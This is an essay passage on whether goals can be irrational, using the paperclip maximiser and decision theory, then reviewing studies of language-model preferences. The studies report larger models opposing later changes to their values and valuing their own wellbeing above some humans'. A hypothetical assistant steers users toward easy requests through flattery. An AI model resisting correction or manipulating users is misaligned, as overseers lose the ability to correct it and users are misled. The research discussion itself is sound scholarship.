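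Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, took the same view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). In a passage that Boris Smus quotes in his reading notes, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental" because it can at best show us how to get somewhere, not where to go. He compares it to a gun for hire, which will serve any goal, good or bad.

An instrumentalist need not think that all ends are equally good. Russell says in the same preface that the world needs compassion, which he counts as an emotion. An instrumentalist can loathe the paperclip maximiser and do everything possible to stop it, but will call it dangerous or monstrous rather than irrational.

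### The argument in premises

We can set out the case for instrumentalism like this:

1. Anyone who criticises a final goal as irrational needs a standard that the goal fails to meet.
2. A standard drawn from the agent's other goals can show only that the goal is a poor means to them or conflicts with them.
3. A standard drawn from outside the agent's goals has no hold on the agent.
4. So no final goal is irrational in itself.

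The demand for a standard is hard to dispute if the standard needn't be a formula. Even someone who simply sees that a life of collecting bottle tops is a waste thinks that it lacks something.

Instrumentalists can advise people to give up a final goal when it interferes with their other goals. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) describes a woman called Amelia who wants, for its own sake, a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. Suppose she will never have one, and she spends so much effort on it that she fails at everything else she cares about. She would achieve more of her other ends if she stopped wanting it. But Hubin points out that advising her to give it up for this reason doesn't imply that anything is wrong with wanting a healthy relationship, just as a house can be too expensive without being a bad house. When preferences are inconsistent,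 the fault likewise lies in how they fit together.

The paperclip maximiser has only one final goal, so it can't be criticised for having final goals that conflict, which is the criticism that works best on people. Oddly, this means that an agent becomes harder to criticise when it cares about fewer things.

The claim that outside standards have no hold on the agent could mean that they don't motivate it, which is true of the maximiser by construction. But a standard can apply to someone it doesn't motivate, as when a pupil who cares nothing for arithmetic gets a sum wrong. The argument works only if the claim means that outside standards give the agent no reasons, and opponents deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. He ought to press it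 if reasons depend on what he desires, but presumably not if they depend on what is worth achieving.

Hume's argument about motivation could support the instrumentalist. If a reason must be able to move the agent through reasoning, and reasoning never moves anyone without a prior desire, then every reason depends on a desire. The first premise is the doubtful one. It is plausible for advice, because there is little point in advising someone who cannot respond, but less plausible for criticism, since we keep criticising a cruel man even when nothing we say moves him. The instrumentalist will answer that he is cruel but not irrational. The question is then whether someone who fails to respond to what is worth doing has thereby failed at reasoning.

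Hubin complains that critics beg the question when they demand that a theory of rationality find fault with final ends, because instrumentalism is the view that rationality cannot fault them. His complaint is fair, but instrumentalists also beg the question if they simply assert that outside standards give no reasons.

### Goals that rest on false beliefs

The four-step argument also overlooks the agent's beliefs, which belong to the agent but are not goals. Hume, however, thought we could call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't achieve the end. He added that, strictly, the judgement is then unreasonable, not the passion.

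This concession is larger than it may look. A man's fear of a burglar is unreasonable if the noise was only the cat, and many final goals rest on beliefs too. A son may want revenge on the person who ruined his father, and want it for its own sake, not to deter anyone or to feel better. If that person turns out to be innocent, the goal loses its point. So does the goal of someone who lives to fulfil an ancient prophecy and then learns that it is a forgery. Neither goal has to be a means to another, yet an ordinary fact undermines it. The argument's conclusion should therefore be the weaker claim that no final goal is irrational apart from the beliefs it rests on.

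A critic might extend this exception by saying that the paperclip maximiser falsely believes paperclips to be worth making. Hume would probably deny that reason could show such a belief to be true or false, because he thought that reasoning covers only relations between ideas and matters of fact. The instrumentalist can reply more simply that the maximiser needn't believe paperclips are worth anything. It knows what they are, how to make them and what people use them for, and its goal rests on no false belief that could be corrected. Hume's exception applies to agents that want things because of what they believe about them, as people often do. Goals that rest on false or confused concepts are a harder case, since correcting the concept may not settle what the agent should want instead.

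Hume was also too optimistic about how quickly desires change with beliefs. He says he stops longing for a fruit whenever someone convinces him that he was wrong about its taste. But some people still dread flying even though they know it is safe. The language model in the maze experiment kept picking up keys when there was no door to unlock. If it had pursued keys only as a means, and had detected that there was no door, it should have stopped collecting them.

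### Korsgaard's objection

Instrumentalists assume that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks what entitles instrumentalists to this assumption.

Hume offers little support for the view that only means can be rational. Suppose a woman wants to catch a train and knows she must leave now, but stays on the sofa. She need not have any false beliefs, so on Hume's account of what is contrary to reason, she has done nothing unreasonable. *Hume and instrumental reason* argues that Hume's arguments rule out every kind of practical reason, including instrumental reason, even when restated with assumptions that modern instrumentalists share.

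Korsgaard reads Hume as identifying people's ends with whatever they actually pursue. In that case the woman wanted the sofa more than the train, and nobody ever fails to take the means to their ends. The rule that people should take those means then cannot guide anyone, because no one can break it. The falling stone raised the same difficulty, since it maximised a utility function written to match whatever it did. Hubin compares such a rule to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who boasts that even the sun obeys him but uses an almanac to schedule his command for a sunset at the time it would happen anyway.

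Instrumentalists can avoid this by separating what people want from what they do. The woman on the sofa, they can say, really wants to catch the train. But then they must add that she ought to do what she really wants rather than what she is about to do. Korsgaard argues that this goes beyond instrumental rationality, because it gives her real desires an authority that no rule about means can supply. Hubin restates the problem as three claims that an instrumentalist seems to accept:

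- Practical reason supports an action only as a means to the agent's ends.
- An end gives us reason to take the means only if there is reason to pursue the end.
- Final ends are beyond rational evaluation in themselves.

Together these imply that there is no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless some ends are also required. Otherwise merely wanting something would have to justify pursuing it, which is hard to believe. Raz observes in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison someone just by setting out to kill them. If he could, the maximiser could create a reason to dismantle a city just by wanting the steel.

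One solution is to reword the rule. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. We don't want to conclude that the ruler ought to intend the killing. Some philosophers therefore say that the ruler ought to either give up the aim, revise the belief, or intend the killing. The rule then requires only that these attitudes fit together. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a ruler who cannot change either the aim or the belief, and so can comply only by intending to kill. The paperclip maximiser is in a similar position. If its goal is fixed and it is right about what making more paperclips requires, it can satisfy the reworded rule only by intending to do what is required.

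### Dreier's reply

The philosopher James Dreier accepts that instrumentalists need one requirement that doesn't depend on any desire, but denies that this commits them to others. The requirement is that if you desire something and believe that an action will bring it about, you ought to do that action. Dreier defends its special status with a puzzle adapted from Lewis Carroll.

In Carroll's story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not the conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion, but it still won't draw the conclusion. Adding premises is useless because the tortoise accepts each one but refuses to make the inference.

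Someone might want to pass an exam and believe that this requires studying, but not connect the two. Giving this person a desire to be instrumentally rational wouldn't help, because they would also fail to take the means to satisfying it. The rule that we should take the means to our ends therefore cannot be just one more goal. Dreier concludes that without this rule nobody could have reasons to act at all. People can ignore moral rules, however, and still act for reasons.

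The puzzle shows that an agent needs some disposition to take means as well as a list of ends, but it is less clear whether it answers Korsgaard. The would-be murderer has this disposition, and Korsgaard asks whether wanting his victim dead gives him any reason to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that sceptics can treat instrumental rationality as a capacity they have and still ask why they should exercise it.

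*Against All Reason?* questions whether the requirement exists. It argues that we must be able to reasonably expect people to follow the requirement, and that they must also be able to violate it. Some formulations meet the first condition and others the second, but none meets both. If this is right, opponents of instrumentalism lose the popular argument that someone who accepts one requirement independent of desire has no principled reason to reject others.

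### Hubin's reply

Hubin rejects the claim that an end can supply reasons for means only if there is a reason for the end itself, and supports this with a comparison to law. A parking regulation may be valid because a council passed it under powers granted by a statute, and the statute is valid because of some more basic law, but the chain has to end somewhere. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it ends in a basic rule that people in that society simply accept. "Valid" means conforming to this rule, so the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Other rulers were accurate if they matched the bar, so it made no sense to ask whether the bar itself was accurate.

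In Hubin's view, an agent's final ends have the same role. They are facts about the agent's psychology, neither rational nor irrational, and an action is rationally advisable if it bears the right relation to them. Instrumentalists can therefore explain how the woman on the sofa goes wrong without claiming there is any reason to want to catch the train.

On this view, calling an action "rational" is only modest praise. To say that an action is rationally advisable for someone is to say that it promotes what they value, which leaves open whether they should do it. Hubin, for example, would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons that their own values give them. Korsgaard wants an "ought" with more authority than this, and Hubin replies that instrumental reason never provided one. So Hubin can agree that nothing counts in favor of the would-be murderer's plan from anyone else's point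 of view. The two philosophers disagree about whether fitting the murderer's own ends is enough to make the poisoning rational for him.

Some philosophers outside the Humean camp also disagree with Korsgaard. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends instrumental reason by appeal to Kant's own theory. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, questions Korsgaard's idea that choosing an end involves endorsing it, and wants to allow for what Wallace calls cleverness. A smoker who thinks he ought to quit may still plan carefully to reach the shop before it closes. If he forgets his money, he has made a mistake, even by the standards of someone who wishes he didn't smoke.

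### What follows for a machine

According to Oxford University Press, popular debate about superintelligence is Humean, because participants assume that a very capable machine could have any goal. On this view, the paperclip maximiser has every kind of rationality there is, because it pursues its end by excellent means.

The maximiser is effective, but if Korsgaard is right, it lacks even instrumental rationality in the full sense. Unless there is reason to make paperclips for their own sake, it has no reason to buy steel or build factories, however reliably these steps lead to paperclips. This is also awkward for those who say that we use intelligence to achieve goals and rationality to set them, because they tend to credit the maximiser with only half of rationality, skill with means. On her view, that skill doesn't count as half of rationality when there is no reason to pursue the end.

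On a less drastic view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Raz, failing to take the means to one's ends is a sign that one's rational capacities aren't working properly, but it doesn't follow that one had any reason to take them. We similarly judge eyesight without asking whether the thing seen was worth looking at. An engineer could likewise say that such a machine plans well and leave open whether there is any reason to carry out its plans.

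Some systems, unlike a stone, seem able to fail by this standard, falling short of their own aims. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to do so in the block-stacking test, when it didn't act on its own remark about measuring more. But it is uncertain whether the model failed to act on a judgement or only produced a sentence that people often write at that point in a task.

Hubin's view is more favourable to the maximiser, but only if the maximiser values what it pursues. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange inner state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees. Quinn could not see how this gave the man any reason to turn on radios, and thought the same problem would arise for desires in general if they were only dispositions to act. Hubin agrees about the radios but replies that a disposition is not yet a desire or a value. People are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings,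 for example, without valuing sleep there. On Hubin's account, reasons come from what an agent values, and valuing requires more than a disposition, though he does not settle what else it requires. A machine that was merely disposed to turn matter into paperclips could therefore do so very effectively and still have no reason to do it.

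## Consistency as a test of goals

Instrumentalists usually hold an agent's goals to one standard: its preferences must be consistent with one another. This is the mildest standard that goes beyond effectiveness, because it rules out some combinations of preferences but no single preference. Decision theorists have defined it precisely, and many AI researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to meet it.

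### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. L ≽ M means the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M means it strictly prefers L. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise.

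| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred | If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N whenever 0 < p < 1 |
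| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides the matter | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N |

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \mathbb{E}_L[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_M[u]$$

Here E_L[u] is the expected utility of L, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. We can find an agent's utilities by asking it to choose between gambles. Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water. We set u(tea) = 1 and u(water) = 0, and offer a choice between coffee for sure and a gamble that yields either tea or water. If the person is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of tea, then u(coffee) = 0.7. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the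 numbers assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a temperature scale.

The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. A utility function only describes its preferences, so a high number means the agent ranks an outcome highly, not that the outcome is good.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms. The usual reason is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Consider again the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and suppose that each preference is strong enough to be worth paying 1 for. A trader who knows this can offer three swaps:

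| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tea | Water | 1 |
| 2 | Water | Coffee | 2 |
| 3 | Coffee | Tea | 3 |

The drinker has the same cup of tea as before and is 3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Instrumentalists can accept the argument because it doesn't rely on any view about which drink is best. The drinker has lost something they care about without gaining anything else they care about.

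A money pump needs someone to run it, though, and a drinker who foresees all three offers can refuse the first. So cyclic preferences are a liability, but how serious depends on who else is around.

An agent also can't easily reason its way out of a cycle. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) treat reasoning as forming new attitudes from existing ones. They argue that it can satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have that one too", but not requirements to avoid conflicting attitudes or to have a view on every question. For example, the tea drinker can infer from preferring tea to coffee and coffee to water that they should prefer tea to water. But they already prefer water to tea, so they now have two directly conflicting preferences, which is worse than before. To escape, they have to drop a preference, and the inference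 doesn't show which one.

### Whether capable agents must be consistent

Writers on AI safety have often used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Since a highly capable agent won't leave itself open to such losses, they conclude that it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

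The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step in a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need extra assumptions about how an agent chooses, so they are not theorems about all agents. Thornley thinks these assumptions are weakest in the arguments for completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Suppose I don't prefer my grandmother's painting to a fine violin, or the violin to the painting. If I am indifferent, a small improvement to either should make me prefer it, so I should prefer the violin with a 10-dollar note in its case to the painting. If I still have no preference with the extra 10 dollars, I have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and my preferences are incomplete.

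There is also a money pump for gaps. Someone who holds the painting might swap it for the violin, and then swap the violin for the same painting with a scratched frame. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a scratched painting when they could have kept an intact one. Their preferences don't require them to make both swaps, though, and they can avoid this outcome by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, once they have given up the intact painting, they will refuse the scratched one and keep the violin.

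Some commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* thought it claimed too much. One replied that Thornley needed a more convincing argument against completeness and would also have to rule out other routes to the same conclusion. Another offered a short proof that an agent must have transitive preferences if it can put a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but answered that it only rules out cyclic preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter accepted that the proof assumes completeness, since an agent with gaps in its preferences could not price every swap.

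The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a "coherence theorem", but they are fairly close on the substance. A capable agent has good reason to avoid cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), at least when others might exploit them, but it can do so without being able to compare every pair of options.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further than Thornley, who was only predicting what AI systems will be like. They suggest that rationality doesn't require completeness either, and cite a proof by Petersen that a choice rule of this kind protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They also object that, for many utility functions, working out which choices maximise them would take more computing than is feasible, so an agent with limited resources may do better by tolerating some inconsistency than by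 using those resources to remove it. This seems right for ordinary cases, since few people would spend a week checking their taste in drinks for cycles to avoid losing 3.

### Perfectly consistent paperclips

The paperclip maximiser passes the test. Let u be the number of paperclips, and let the machine choose whichever lottery has the higher expected u. It will prefer a 50% chance of 300 paperclips, and otherwise none, to a guaranteed 100, because the gamble yields 150 on average.

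- Of any two expected numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so its preferences are complete.
- They are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the difference between their expected numbers but never reverses it, so independence holds.
- Continuity holds too. The machine ranks 300 clips above 200 and 200 above none. A 90% chance of 300 is still better than a certain 200, and a 10% chance is worse.

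A machine whose goal was to minimise the number of paperclips would also pass the test, with u equal to minus that number. So would Hume's person who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Even a falling stone maximises some utility function. The axioms concern only the pattern of an agent's preferences, so replacing every paperclip with a cured patient would not change the result.

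People often fail the completeness requirement, because they can't always say how they would trade time with their children against work or friends. If consistency were enough to make goals rational, the paperclip maximiser's goals would be more rational than those of almost anyone alive.

### Maurice and the mountains

Consistency seems at least to forbid cyclic preferences. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argued that instrumentalists aren't entitled even to this requirement. In his terms, a moderate Humean thinks any consistent preferences are rationally acceptable, whereas an extreme Humean accepts any combination of preferences at all. Broome tried to show that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one.

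His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home. This looks like a plain cycle. But as Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells the story, Maurice has an explanation. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would look like a coward. If he stayed at home when he could have gone to Rome, he wouldn't. So he sees two different ways of staying at home, and his ranking is

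$$H_r \succ R \succ M \succ H_m$$

Here R is the trip to Rome, M is the trip to the mountains, H_r is staying at home after refusing Rome, and H_m is staying at home after refusing the mountains. This ranking has no cycle and fits all three of his choices.

Maurice can even tell the trader that, on his account, the money bought him something. Suppose he is planning to stay at home, pays 1 to go mountaineering instead, pays 1 to change to Rome, and pays 1 to stay at home after all. He is back at home and 3 poorer. But once the trader had offered him the mountains, staying at home would have meant refusing them. Now he is staying at home instead of going to Rome, and he likes that outcome best of all.

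Maurice's explanation is sensible enough, but anyone can copy it. The tea drinker can reply that tea chosen over coffee is one thing and tea chosen over water is another. By writing the rejected option into the description of the outcome, we can remove any cycle whatever. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity then forbids no pattern of choices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

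1. Consistency can forbid a pattern of choices only if something limits which differences between outcomes may count.
2. One possible limit is to treat two outcomes as distinct only if the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to allow the distinction but require the agent to be indifferent unless the difference makes a preference rational.
3. Both limits imply that some preferences are irrational because of what they are about.
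4. Moderate Humeans deny that any preference is irrational for that reason.
5. So they must either accept every pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

The third step is the important one, and it doesn't depend on any grand theory of the good. Most of us would let Maurice count cowardice as a relevant difference. We would be less patient with someone who counted the direction of a teacup's handle as one, and paid all afternoon to switch it between left and right. Treating these two people differently means judging that some things are worth caring about and others aren't.

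### The instrumentalist's replies

James Dreier, who defended instrumentalism against Korsgaard, replies that Maurice's own concerns can set the limit. If Maurice cares about the relation between mountaineering and the alternative of staying at home, there really are two outcomes for him. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed and didn't mind, they are irrational. As a test, Dreier asks whether Maurice would prefer being at home having refused Rome to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him this choice, because anyone who can choose mountaineering is no longer choosing only between home and Rome, but he can still think about it and have a preference.

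Mamou objects that the test gives the wrong result for other people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she would rather go to the mountains than stay at home, and she loves Rome even more. But being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She therefore distinguishes between two ways of being in Rome, and there is no reason to think she would prefer any kind of evening at home to skiing. She fails Dreier's test even though her choices make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could test every such pair instead, but then people would have to rank a great many impossible alternatives to count as rational.

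Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently. Decision theory begins with a description of the choice, which is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, there are three outcomes and he is inconsistent. If he also cares about looking like a coward, there are four and he is consistent. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Decision theory doesn't determine which one is right, and according to Mamou, neither does moderate Humeanism. Broome expected moderate Humeanism to settle a question that has to be answered earlier, when the choice is described.

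This saves the theory, but whoever describes the options must still answer Broome's question. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might succeed at that stage. I think Dreier's answer is better for an instrumentalist, even if his test needs repair, because there is often evidence about what people care about besides the choices in dispute. We can ask Maurice, or see whether he blushes. Consistency then does forbid something, namely circular preferences that could be made consistent only by citing differences the person doesn't care about. It gives no grounds for criticizing someone who sincerely cares about teacup handles, but an instrumentalist was presumably willing to accept that.

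An observer who is free to redescribe the outcomes of a system's choices can make nearly any system look consistent, while a coarse description can make a sensible system look confused. It is harder to justify a particular description for a machine than for a person, because we often have little evidence of what the machine cares about apart from its choices. Anyone who tests an AI system for consistency therefore has to decide first how to describe the outcomes.

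### Consistency in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders to allow for a bias towards one position. They also repeated the questions because models don't always give the same answer.

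They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation around it, σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

$$\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu(x)-\mu(y),\qquad s^2=\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x is one unit better on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If a utility function of this kind predicts answers that the researchers did not use to fit it, the preferences are consistent in the relevant sense.

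Larger models were more consistent on nearly every measure. Their answers were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted those answers better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. The utilities that larger models gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

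The content of these preferences was less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates by fitting a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then finding the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later, but they were also more strongly against gaining power by force.

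In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the rate at which it chose its highest-utility option in open questions fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%. So the training changed the model's preferences much more than it changed how often its answers followed them. One would expect this if the content of a model's preferences and their consistency can vary separately.

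### What the forced choice leaves out

Answers in the A-or-B format can't show that an agent's preferences are complete, because an agent with a preferential gap between two outcomes, in Thornley's sense, still has to answer "A" or "B". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same objection to the data that developers collect from people to train AI systems, because those people usually have to pick a winner too.

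*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much this matters for the finding about human lives. When GPT-4o compared 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" for every pair.

This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, but it doesn't prove that the model values them equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and "no preference" could be a polite answer learned in training. It could also express a preferential gap, where the model neither prefers one option nor values both equally. We could test for indifference by adding a life to one side, since an agent that values all lives equally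 should then prefer the larger number.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities persisted through translation into other languages, rewording, and irrelevant text before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a more substantial change by varying the task the model was doing when it had to choose. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task.

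The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But trade-offs can change a lot even when the order doesn't. If saving a life has a utility of 4 and a million dollars has a utility of 2, the ratio is 2. If the utility of saving a life rises to 10 in another context, the order stays the same but the ratio becomes 5. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, when the task was a school essay, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

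Trhlik and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and that the smallest model was the least sensitive. Five models provide only weak evidence of a trend, but the result suggests that a model can become more consistent within one setting without becoming more consistent across settings.

If a model trades lives for money at one rate in an essay and at another in a video script, one could still defend it as consistent by giving Maurice's reply, that a life saved in an essay and a life saved in a video script are different outcomes. Few people would accept this, because we don't think the value of a life depends on what one is writing. But as Broome would point out, that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and it doesn't follow from any axiom.

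Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect anything besides the answers to such questions. They first repeated the original test with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out answers. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which reward had been promised for each.

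| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked highly, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| Told that it was "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that would fund something harmful, compared with no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The preferences were highly consistent, but they did not detectably increase the models' effort.

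This doesn't show that the preferences have no influence. A person might sincerely hope that a competition benefits one charity and still write the same essay for another. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused.

Results from other settings are also mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that preferences estimated from direct questions don't carry over straightforwardly to strategic games. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function could produce the numbers models give when they quantify a user's description of what they want, and finds that the numbers are not self-consistent. But *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*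 (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results describe their later behavior much better than the preferences they state.

The critics argue convincingly that the exchange rates are not fixed facts about a model, and that a neat utility function is poor evidence of a strong motive. But their results are not reassuring about what the model prefers. If a model favours one nationality in some contexts and not in others, it could become consistent by dropping the bias or by extending it to every context. Either change would raise its score on a consistency test by the same amount.

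### Whether more consistency is better

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that consistency is always an improvement, and argue that complete preferences can make an assistant worse. They reject expected utility as a norm for AI systems partly because it is unnecessary, for the reasons already given about gaps and the computation required, and partly because it is insufficient, since it places no limits on what an agent wants as an end in itself.

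Suppose an assistant scores 1 for each easy request it fulfils but averages only 0.4 for each hard one, because it often fails at those. If it maximises its total score over a long period, it would rather users made easy requests. It therefore has a reason to steer them that way, for example by flattering them or by making hard requests sound pointless. Its preferences are consistent, but they cause trouble because they cover which requests it receives as well as how it handles them.

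Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest deliberately leaving an AI assistant's preferences incomplete. The assistant would have complete preferences about how to respond to any given series of requests, but no preference between one series and another, and no reason to influence which one it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

The proposal also changes how we should read the findings about context. A good tool should pursue different aims in different tasks, so variation between contexts is not a fault in itself. It becomes one when the user didn't ask for it and would object to it, as most people would if the value a system placed on a life depended on the text's format. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge such cases by standards that suit the system's social role, such as that of an assistant, so a system with perfectly consistent preferences could still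 be a bad assistant. They want the people affected to negotiate those standards.

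## Whether some goals are irrational in themselves

Consistency cannot rule out any single final goal, so a critic of the paperclip maximiser's goal has to appeal to substantive rationality, which requires goals that there is good reason to have. Philosophers have mostly debated this requirement by imagining people who are well informed and competent but want very odd things. These examples make different points, though writers often cite them together as if they made the same one.

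### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The best-known example is from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and he cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares what he will feel on a future Tuesday. If he must choose between a very painful operation next Tuesday and a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. To rule out the obvious excuses, Parfit specifies that the man knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. The man also doesn't think of the pain as a penance or expect it to toughen him.

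Parfit's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man's preference is consistent, and he may satisfy it with perfect skill.
2. It treats pain on Tuesdays differently from pain on other days, although the day makes the pain no better or worse.
3. A preference that draws a line where nothing makes a difference is open to rational criticism.
4. So rationality requires more than suitable means and consistent preferences.

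We can check the first premise with numbers. Let the man's utility be minus the total pain he will feel on days other than Tuesday. If the Tuesday operation causes 10 units of pain and the Wednesday operation causes 1, their utilities are 0 and −1, so he chooses Tuesday. An agent that always maximises this quantity satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, just as the paperclip maximiser does. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) grants that the man's instrumental rationality could be impeccable, but takes no stand on whether the man is irrational.

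The third premise needs some care, because Parfit did not think that all strange preferences are irrational. Some people love cold showers and others can't stand the squeak of chalk, and neither group is making a mistake. Parfit objected to how some people choose between pains, whatever they find painful. He imagined another man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain starting in 13 months over two weeks of pain starting in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A third man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but gives nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. He doesn't care much about people beyond the one-mile limit, and he hasn't adopted it as a policy to keep his giving under control.

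These men exaggerate how ordinary people tend to care more about the near future and about their neighbours. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that indifference to future Tuesdays is like our bias towards the near, only "more obviously arbitrary". The comparison makes the example harder to dismiss as a fantasy, but it also means that a premise which implies that the Tuesday man is irrational might imply the same of nearly everyone. Parfit thought it perhaps defensible to care less about a pain because it is further off, but he found it hard to believe that anyone could have a reason to halve their concern at exactly 12 months.

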